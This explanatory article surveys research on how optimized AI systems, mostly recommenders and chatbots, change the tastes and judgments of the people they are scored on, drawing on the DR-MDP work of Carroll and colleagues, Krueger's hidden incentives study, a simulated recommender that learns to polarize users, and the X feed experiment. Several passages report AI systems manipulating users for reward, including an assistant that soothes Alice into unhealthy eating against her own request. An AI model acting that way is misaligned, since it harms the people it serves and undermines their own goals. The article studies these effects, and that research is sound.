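# How AI systems change the enjoyment, wants and judgments they are optimized to satisfy

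## The signals, the person and the feedback loop

Companies tune many AI systems to raise a signal, which is a number that people produce, such as the stars they give a song, the minutes they spend on a video, or how often they prefer its answer to another. The system and its training process together form an optimizer, because they keep whatever behavior raises the signal. People's tastes and opinions change with what they see, hear and read, though engineers usually treat them as a fixed target. A service that picks someone's music for a year can therefore get higher ratings by finding songs that suit the listener's taste or by changing that taste to suit the songs. Such a change in taste is an induced shift, meaning a change in a person's enjoyment, wants or judgments that would not have occurred without the system.

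### Three kinds of signal

Reported enjoyment is how much people say they liked something. YouTube, for example, surveys viewers and asks them to rate videos they have watched. Revealed choice is what people do, regardless of what they say, such as playing, skipping, saving, hiding or leaving. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pinterest recommender that learns from such choices. A considered judgment is a person's evaluation after reflection, such as whether advice was good or an evening was well spent. Chatbots are an everyday example. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update had made the chatbot too agreeable and that OpenAI was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is a choice signal, so one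 product can draw on several kinds of signal at once.

The signals can conflict because they reflect different things in a person. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives while it lasts, and wanting is the motivation to seek or continue it. Surveys mostly measure liking, while clicks mostly measure wanting. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that nudges people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. Watch time rises whether or not they enjoy the series. A person's judgment can differ from both liking and wanting. Someone may enjoy a night of videos, want another, and still conclude that the night was wasted. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered in roughly this way, with momentary wants, practical goals,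 a sense of identity and abstract values all active at once and sometimes in conflict.

The gap between inferred and reported interest is large enough to measure. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey in the video feed that asked viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the last video matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb marked as a match, only 48.3% were a match by the viewers' own answers. A model trained on those answers raised this precision to 63.2%.

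But asking people what they want does not always work better than watching what they choose. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found in an experiment that people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through choices than through written instructions. On average, choices on just two well-selected questions worked as well as the instructions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in chatbot answers with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who valued a quality favored models that others saw as strong on it, but did not favor answers that scored higher on text-based measures of it.

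### Reward, policy and horizon

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and learns to favor actions that bring more reward. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. The horizon is how many future steps the training takes into account.

The Pinterest system shows what these words mean in practice. At each step it observes a summary of the user's interests plus the most recent items, with the user's response to each. Its action is to show one item out of roughly a hundred million. The reward adds up the predicted chances of each kind of response, multiplied by weights $c_i$ that engineers choose:

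$$r_t = \sum_i c_i \, P(f_i \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is what the system observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the item it shows, and $f_i$ is a response such as a save or a hide. The best policy has the highest expected total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, only the immediate reward counts when $\gamma = 0$, and all future rewards count equally when $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

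Older recommenders are mostly myopic, meaning that they consider only the next step and show whatever has the best predicted immediate response. A policy with a longer horizon can show a weaker item now to make the rest of the session better. When Ben Ayed and colleagues tested their multi-step policy on a video platform, the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The paper calls its goal "user satisfaction", but that figure measures engagement, meaning observable use, rather than how much people liked the videos.

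This system's planning horizon ends when the user leaves. During a simulated session, the summary of the user's interests stays fixed and only the list of recent items changes. So the simulated training cannot account for tastes that develop over months. Those tastes still influence later versions, because the engineers train them on logs of real sessions.

### Once round the loop

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a feedback loop that runs from behavior to data, to the algorithm, to exposure and back to behavior. For example, a music service might add a few jazz tracks to the playlist of a listener who has never cared for jazz. After some weeks of hearing them, she follows the music better and enjoys it more, and her ratings for jazz rise from 5 to 7. The service retrains its model on the new ratings, the model now predicts that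 listeners like her enjoy jazz, and her next playlist has more of it. Although nobody planned this, the service is now fitting its choices to a taste that it helped to form.

The loop can also close at other points. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use the term "individual feedback loop" only when the person changes, as when the news articles someone receives shift their opinion on a political issue. In a "feature feedback loop", only the observable record changes. For example, the time a user spends on some content depends on what the system suggested earlier, even if the user's interests have not changed. Retraining creates another loop, since the new data cover only the items the system showed.

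Exposure can strongly influence choices even without personalization. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but which songs dominated varied widely between identical settings. Quality, as measured in a control condition, poorly predicted popularity. Download counts like these record what people chose, but they are weak evidence of what people would have chosen from a different list.

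### One rise in ratings, four causes

Suppose a music service asks listeners to rate songs from 1 to 10, and the average rating rises from 6 to 8 over a year. The service may have gotten better at finding songs that each listener would have rated 8 all along. Listeners' tastes may have changed, so that they now enjoy songs that used to leave them lukewarm. They may be using the scale differently, giving an 8 to songs they enjoy only as much as those they used to give a 6. Or dissatisfied listeners may have left. If 60 out of 100 listeners give an 8 and the other 40 give a 3, the average is 6. When those 40 cancel their subscriptions, the average rises to 8, even though the remaining listeners haven't changed.

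One check is to play last year's songs again to the same people.

| Cause of the rise | Same listener, same old song | Induced shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Better matching | 6, as before | No |
| Changed taste | 8, up from 6 | Yes, if it would not have happened without the service |
| Changed use of the scale | 8, up from 6 | Not in enjoyment |
| Departure of dissatisfied users | 8 from those who stayed, as before | No |

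Better matching gives people more enjoyable evenings, but it does not count as a shift in the person because they respond to any particular song as they always did. Changes in how listeners use a rating scale are harder to classify. Listeners who give the same opinion a different rating have changed only their reporting habits. But if they have come to hold music to a lower standard, their judgment has changed, and this is an induced shift in judgment if the service caused it.

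The replay cannot separate changed taste from changed use of the scale, since the old song earns an 8 in both cases. Separating them takes a second measure, which *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) provides for an online labor market where employers rate freelancers. The share of workers with a perfect public score grew from 33% to 85% in six years. For part of that time, the platform also collected private ratings that workers never saw, and these fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Judging by the written comments, more than half of the six-year rise was inflation. The likely cause was employers' reluctance to harm workers, since the private ratings also started to climb when the platform began to publish their averages.

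Users' standards can also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and may vote that both are bad. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, so version updates can't explain the results. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and controlling for the content of the questions barely reduced the rise. The share also rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter, identified by network address, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it either. Voters' ranking of the models held steady. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the start.

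Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, although a typical model from the last month would have been expected to score about 78% against one from the first. Stricter judging had roughly offset the improvement in answers. A flat signal is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. The pattern fits a standard that follows the progress of chatbots in general, so it would be a stretch to say that any one chatbot induced the shift.

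The claim that a system has become better at matching users' tastes is easiest to defend with a randomized test. In Meta's test of over 10 million users, the version that used the survey model received 5.4% more high survey ratings and 6.84% fewer low ones. Both groups answered over the same period, so a general change in how people use the rating scale cannot explain the difference. Retention also improved, so it is unlikely that ratings rose because unhappy users left. It is harder to rule out that the system changed users' tastes, because people who watch a different mix of videos may come to like different videos.

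Users who leave are easy to overlook because they stop producing data. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that work worse for non-native speakers. If these users give up, developers receive recordings only from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a simulated recommender developed a lasting imbalance between two groups of users even though neither was under-represented at the start.

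### Influence, incentive and manipulation

The jazz playlist influenced the listener because it affected what she enjoys. That would be true even of a purely myopic system, whose training gave no credit for her later ratings. But under the informal definition of Carroll, Chan and colleagues, a system has an incentive to influence her if doing so increases the reward it receives during training. If training also counts next year's ratings, and jazz lovers happen to be easier to please, then turning her into a jazz lover increases that reward. (The stricter notion of an influence incentive, on which every best-scoring policy changes the person, needs a formal treatment.) Longer horizons create more opportunities for such influence. No recommender can addict anyone in a single step, but one that optimizes over many steps could do so gradually.

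A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but too little data or training to learn how. Language models can also pick up manipulative ways of talking without that incentive, by imitating human text that contains them.

Manipulation is the narrowest of these ideas and the most disputed. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions use some combination of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, with no consensus on which are essential. In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning around the effect of its behavior on some objective, which makes no claim about whether it has a mind. Covertness, meaning that the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, is a useful warning sign, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) notes that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. Harm is also an imperfect test, since changing the default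 on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations by exploiting inertia, and many people would call that result good. An induced shift may also involve no manipulation, and someone who learns to love jazz from a playlist has usually not been wronged.

### An accurate signal from a changed person

Some signals misrepresent the person. Meta's old rules did so whenever they marked a video as a match and the viewer disagreed. Lerman argues that behavioral data systematically misrepresent people, because fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than reflective preferences and so have more weight in what the algorithm learns. Better surveys or different reward weights can reduce these errors.

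*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case that better measurements of satisfaction would not resolve. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, even if that means refusing her later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about health raised her satisfaction more than continuing to encourage her did, so the assistant soothes her and supports the unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, and a survey would record this correctly, but no measurement of her present state can settle whether her later satisfaction should outweigh her earlier wishes.

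Measuring a preference can also change it. Kanwal and Tran treat every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in it. They cite the classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A long, careful interview about what Alice wants might leave her wanting something new.

If well-being consists only of enjoyment, Alice's satisfaction counts fully in the assistant's favor, and only later harm to her health could count against it. On some other theories, a life goes well when a person enjoys things that are worth enjoying. Training that scores only enjoyment can lead people to enjoy things that aren't worth enjoying. Alice, for example, eats her fast food without guilt but still has the illness that made her ask for help.

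## Why maximizing a changeable signal rewards changing the person

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, a transition rule that gives the chances of each next state, and one reward function that never changes. It therefore cannot represent someone like Alice, who wants healthy food at first and is content with fast food later. Carroll and colleagues, who describe Alice's case in a 2024 paper, extend the model so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. This makes it possible to calculate when changing a person raises the score.

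### Letting the reward function change

The extended model is a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, as before. Each $\theta$ in the set $\Theta$ is a condition the person can be in, including their preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward the person gives a step when in condition $\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the person's next condition. An action can therefore earn a reward now and also change how the person rewards later steps.

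The conditions include more than tastes. In practice, engineers would have to learn $R_\theta$ from feedback, and no current method can fully distinguish a new taste from the effects of a passing mood, a false belief or having just eaten. Someone who starts rating the same songs higher would also seem to have a new reward function, whether or not they enjoy the songs more.

An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with a single $\theta$. Once there are several, the phrase "best policy" has no clear meaning until someone decides which version of the person evaluates each step. The real-time reward objective uses the person as they are at that step, so the total over a horizon of $H$ steps is:

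$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The best policy under this objective is the one with the highest expected total. The objective, one of eight the paper compares, has some intuitive appeal, since the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. Engineers can also end up with this objective without choosing it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning already maximize roughly this, because a click comes from the user as they are when the video appears.

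A single reward function can also work without the new formalism if the person's condition is treated as part of the state. On the most natural reading, though, the person's current condition then determines the reward at each step, which is the real-time objective again.

Defining influence also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way a person's reward functions would change under an inaction policy, in which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it alters that course or makes some courses more or less likely. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences the person, so there is no such incentive if even one of those policies leaves the person on the baseline course. Inaction is harder to identify in practice than to define formally, because a news feed has to show something. In one example, the researchers treat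 ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender either shows him one or leaves him alone. Showing him one makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to disliking them.

As his old self, Bob gives −100 to seeing a conspiracy theory and +10 to being left alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives +100 to seeing another one and −100 to being left alone. The totals under the real-time objective depend on the horizon:

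| Horizon | Show him one at every step | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob earns less total reward than leaving him alone over one or two steps, but more over three or more. The first push earns 110 less than leaving him alone and each later push earns 90 more, so two later pushes more than make up for the first. Mixing the two actions does not help, because waiting to push only delays the gains, and leaving Bob alone once he is a conspiracy theorist carries a penalty of 100. Pushing can also earn more when the steps go on forever and engineers discount later rewards. It does so whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.55, which is a fairly heavy discount.

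Bob yields 100 points per step as a conspiracy theorist and 10 as himself, so maximizing points favors turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even if nobody intends it.

The numbers are invented, so a skeptic may suspect that the conclusion depends on them. If Bob dreads this future, perhaps his initial −100 should be far more negative, and more so the longer he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could likewise raise his own numbers to protect his new outlook, the earlier Bob could respond, and the escalation would never end.

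A more serious worry is that adding the two Bobs' points together makes sense only if both Bobs use the same scale. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether points can be compared across different versions of a person, and the researchers do not try to settle the question. This problem counts against the real-time objective as an account of what is good for Bob. It counts less against the prediction about the recommender, because an optimizer adds up the points whether or not the total is meaningful.

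Bob's two selves disagree about what they want. In another of the paper's examples, the person prefers to be left alone both before and after being influenced, yet influencing them still earns a higher total. At first, the person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to a push. After a push, they give 25 to being left alone and 20 to another push. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, while pushing nine times and stopping for the last step earns 185. Because the changed person rates everything higher, a system earns more by keeping them changed, against their wishes at every step. The score would be the same whether they were happier in that condition or just more generous with points.

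This arithmetic doesn't show that influence is bad. The paper gives a second example with the same numbers as Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She hates being nudged while she is tired but wants more nudges once she has energy. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of what happens to Diana, though others would say the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. The DR-MDP is the same in both examples, so an objective defined only on its structure must treat them alike.

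### When influence must eventually pay

Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes Bob's arithmetic. It applies to DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions and no randomness, where the person has an original condition and a changed one, and cannot return to the original after changing. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the person has changed than any policy earns without ever changing them. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person.

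The proof compares the limited, one-time loss from bringing about the change with the gain at every step afterwards. Even if the gain per step is small, over enough steps the total exceeds any fixed loss.

"Long enough" can be very long. If the change first loses 110 points and then gains a tenth of a point per step, breaking even takes 1,100 steps. The sum in the theorem is also undiscounted. With a discount factor below 1, the later gains add up to a finite amount that may never make up for the initial loss.

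The most important condition is that the changed person be easier to please. If a listener would be no easier to please as a jazz lover, the theorem gives no reason to expect an incentive to make her one. But a service has many users and many possible ways to change them, and the condition is met if only some of those changes would make people easier to please.

The assumption that a person can't return to an earlier state is also restrictive. It excludes Bob, who recovers as soon as the recommender leaves him alone, even though influencing him still increases the reward. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so influence can increase the reward in other cases it doesn't cover. It also concerns the best policies, which a real system with limited data may never find.

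### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

If long horizons reward influence, shortening them might help, but Carroll and colleagues found that earlier researchers disagreed about this. Some recommended myopic systems, while others gave examples in which myopic systems influence people or longer horizons remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

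One effect of shortening the horizon is to prevent kinds of influence that take many steps, such as teaching a difficult idea or slowly building a habit. A system whose training episodes last 20 steps cannot carry out influence that needs at least 50 steps during training.

The horizon also determines whether influence increases total reward. The recommender can change Bob in a single step, but with a horizon of one or two steps, it has too little time afterward to make up the reward it loses by changing him.

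Both of these effects favor short horizons. The remaining one favors longer horizons, because a short one can leave out the later harm from influence. In the paper's clickbait example, a recommender can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns higher rewards at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and they give lower rewards from then on. A system that counts only the next step, the shortest possible horizon, chooses clickbait for every user who still trusts it, and so changes them for the worse. With a longer horizon, the system accounts for the loss of trust and chooses ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

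A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also learn to show habit-forming sequences of videos because they keep people coming back. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case and add that researchers do not yet know whether current recommenders find harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive to influence a person can appear and disappear as the horizon grows. In one worked example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each later step, eventually going negative. Influence has the higher total at horizons of 6 to 15 steps and the lower total at all others. In another example, admittedly contrived, influence has the higher total at every odd horizon and the lower total at every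 even one. A shorter horizon is therefore not always safer, and an engineer choosing one would have to know how the particular audience responds over time.

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Many recommenders that count as myopic choose the item with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure. In 2016, for example, YouTube's system picked videos by the expected watch time for the whole session. Such a system optimizes only one choice at a time, but its predictions already include what happens later. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly deploy the system, collect new data and retrain the predictions, each round improves the policy as a standard reinforcement learning method would. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, the process converges on the best long-horizon policy. This result is idealized, because real predictions contain errors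 and audiences change. Still, Carroll and colleagues suggest treating the longest period covered by any of the system's measures as its effective horizon.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether the training method can undo a system's myopia. They studied systems that change the data they will later receive. For instance, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. In their terms, an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the score, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behavior even with ample capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the system is scored the same way.

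They first built two very small tests. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round, so always cooperating earns more in the long run. The training counted only points from the current round, so a truly myopic learner should defect, and simple learners almost always did.

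The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. One likely reason is that selection favored learners whose earlier cooperation was increasing their rewards, even though each learner still optimized only for the current round.

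That is probably not the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when replacement happened after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and a learning method can wrongly attribute the rewards to it. Consistent with this, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in 10 of 30 runs without any population. Those runs needed specially chosen starting conditions, without which Q-learning always learned to defect.

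The larger experiment simulated a news site with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing the top article always increases that user type's interest in similar articles. How much the top article interests users also affects how likely they are to return. The simulation therefore includes changes in both tastes and audience, either of which can raise average ratings.

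Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, using the same random starting points for both. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

Faster learning alone might produce faster change, so the researchers also compared the two versions at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. The data fit their conclusion that only fairly strong predictors could exploit the incentive, but one toy environment is little basis for expecting the same threshold elsewhere. Moving the learners between copies of the environment largely prevented cooperation in the small tests but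 did not work on the simulated news site.

### A recommender that polarizes its users

Krueger and colleagues used simple networks that learned to predict clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked what happens when a recommender is designed to plan ahead. They start from the premise that a record of clicks leaves out much about the person. Two students may click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but only the first will be interested in an article about national politics.

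The researchers therefore add the user's hidden preferences to a causal diagram of the recommendation process. One path in the diagram runs from a recommendation to the user's later preferences, then to later clicks and to reward. The researchers call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward along this path. The system "exploits" user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. Engagement figures alone are not enough to tell whether a system that could tamper with its users is doing so.

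The simulation has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and each user receives 30 recommendations. The simulation represents each user as three click probabilities, one per source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The five users in the training population range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. When users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

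Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with basic Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy in problems like this one. The deep neural network version, which is more common in industry, might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. After training the recommender, they ran 10,000 test episodes for each user.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing articles, which helped it identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom the polarization rule did not affect, mostly got centrist articles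 throughout. This difference is good evidence that the recommender had learned which users it could influence. It followed the same three phases with four users who had not been part of the training.

The researchers also tested a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of an episode and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar total rewards, so in this simulation the company would have given up little by using a policy that does not rely on polarizing users. Yet when the researchers retrained the Q-learning recommender several times, it kept learning the polarizing strategy.

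### What the simulations can establish

A simulation permits comparisons that are impossible with real users, such as running the same audience twice from the same starting point. It can also show that an ordinary learning method finds a strategy nobody programmed. The polarization study is strong evidence of this, because its recommender gave up clicks early on to get more later, which is hard to explain as just matching content to users' existing preferences.

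However, the researchers assumed how users would respond. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built shifts into their news site, so the experiment can show only whether a training method makes them faster or larger. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise assumed that opposing articles would polarize people, then found that a recommender used this effect. If real readers responded by losing interest in politics, the same method would presumably learn something else. A simulation with 30 recommendations from three sources also cannot show whether a system with millions of items and noisy data would find such a strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans call for simulations with longer episodes, more sources, more realistic reactions and deep Q-learning.

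The simulations and the theorem therefore support the claim that if people respond to a system in ways that make them easier to please, and its training counts the later rewards, a capable learner can be expected to exploit those responses. How strongly real people respond has to be measured in human studies.

### Changing people without an incentive to do so

The formal definition of an influence incentive is deliberately broad. If training rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible, its best policy ignores people's tastes, but a random stream of videos could still leave viewers with different tastes than no videos would. Every best policy would then change people, so Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive. Other researchers would call it a side effect and use the word "incentive" only when changing the person is a means to a higher score.

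A system can shift people systematically without having an incentive, in that narrower sense, to do so, as a myopic music service does when its playlists lead a listener to like jazz. If it plays much the same popular songs to millions of people, it can move all their tastes in one direction. On the simulated news site, interests also drifted under the learners trained without a population.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from forbidding the change and from giving the system an incentive to keep people as they are. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. But the myopic service's training never rewarded changing listeners, so removing that reward would not stop its playlists from changing them.

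## Recommenders and changes in taste and opinion

The simulated recommenders could exploit only the reactions that researchers had built into the simulated users, so we also need to know how real people react. Psychologists have studied how exposure changes liking for decades, mostly in short laboratory experiments. Field experiments on working platforms are newer and more often measure what people watch and think than what they enjoy.

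### How exposure could move tastes

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three well-known psychological effects into rules for how a person's tastes change after each recommendation. A list of numbers $p_t$ describes the person's taste at step $t$, and a matching list $v_t$ describes the item shown. The numbers in $v_t$ might stand for how much jazz or sport the item contains. The person's rating is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, plus random noise.

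Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Under this rule, taste moves a fraction $g$ of the way toward whatever the system shows:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + g\,(v_t - p_t)$$

Each exposure leaves a fraction $1-g$ of the gap, so $n$ exposures to the same item leave $(1-g)^n$ of it. With $g = 0.1$, seven exposures close about half the gap and ten close about 65%, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If a listener's taste for jazz starts at 0 and the service keeps playing a track at 1, her taste reaches about 0.65 after ten plays, even if she enjoys none of them, because the rule doesn't depend on her ratings. In the simulations, a recommender that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating eventually repeated one item, and the user's taste converged on it.

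Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what brought good results and avoid what brought bad ones. In this model, it depends on surprise, the difference between the rating $r_t$ a person gives an item and the rating $\bar r_t$ they expected. The expected rating is an average of past ratings, weighted toward recent ones.

$$s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t), \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + g\,|s_t|\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(s_t)\,v_t - p_t\big)$$

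A pleasant surprise moves taste toward the item, and a disappointment moves it toward the item's opposite. If a listener expects 0.5 and a track earns 0.9, her taste moves about 4% of the way toward the track when $g = 0.1$. The rule predicts cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. When a recommender keeps repeating an item she liked, her expectations rise until the item no longer surprises her. A slight disappointment then lowers her next rating, which disappoints her further, and she loses interest until her expectations have fallen far enough for something else to exceed them. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of these cycles in the psychological literature they reviewed. Either the formula is wrong or psychologists have not studied this kind of repeated stimulus.

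Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to its usual level after a change. Here each step moves taste toward a fixed resting point $b$, whatever the recommender shows:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + g\,(b - p_t)$$

On its own, this rule predicts that every induced shift fades. Combined with mere exposure, it limits how far taste can shift. Suppose that constant jazz pulls the listener toward 1 with $g = 0.1$ while adaptation pulls her back toward 0 with $g = 0.01$. Her taste settles at about 0.91, where the two pulls balance. If the service then stops playing music that affects her taste, half of that shift fades in about 69 steps. Under mere exposure alone, none of it would fade until other music pulled her elsewhere, so the two rules give different predictions about what happens when people leave an algorithm.

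The laboratory findings that Curmei and colleagues collect show that exposure can make people like something more or less. In one experiment, people saw pictures of fictitious products in different proportions, and each extra exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. But people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it, and their happiness with paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. The same listener could tire of a song while growing to like its genre. These exposures were short, and nobody knows the right value of $g$ for a real platform. Curmei and colleagues did not test their rules on data from a working recommender.

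In simulation, a recommender scored well by changing its users' tastes. It showed only items in the direction its estimate of a user's taste had just moved. When users grew to like the kinds of items they were shown (the mere-exposure effect), they circled through the range of tastes faster, and the recommender beat a standard one on both average rating and variety. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than the standard one. Where exposure changes tastes, a company that tracked only ratings and variety would therefore prefer the recommender designed to change its users.

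### Seven weeks on X

The strongest field evidence that a recommender changes opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made use of X's two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts.

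In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to one feed or the other. They paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks and surveyed them before and after. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the second, and about 85% of those said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers compared people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it.

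Some participants had been using the chronological feed before the study and others the algorithmic one, so the design contains two experiments. Among 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, it measures the effect of switching the algorithm on. Among the other 3,759, it measures the effect of switching the algorithm off. The raw results after seven weeks were:

| Feed before → feed assigned | Republican policy priorities (average share) | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view | Follows a conservative account |
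|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

Switching on the algorithm made people's opinions more conservative. They gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

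The researchers also report these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The shift was 0.11 standard deviations for policy priorities, 0.08 for the Trump investigations and 0.12 toward pro-Kremlin views on the war. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by a statistically insignificant 0.02. The group that had it switched off was three times as large, so the study would probably have detected a reversal of similar size.

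Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt toward one party than the other). Well-being did not detectably change either, although people who switched to the algorithm used X 0.14 standard deviations more.

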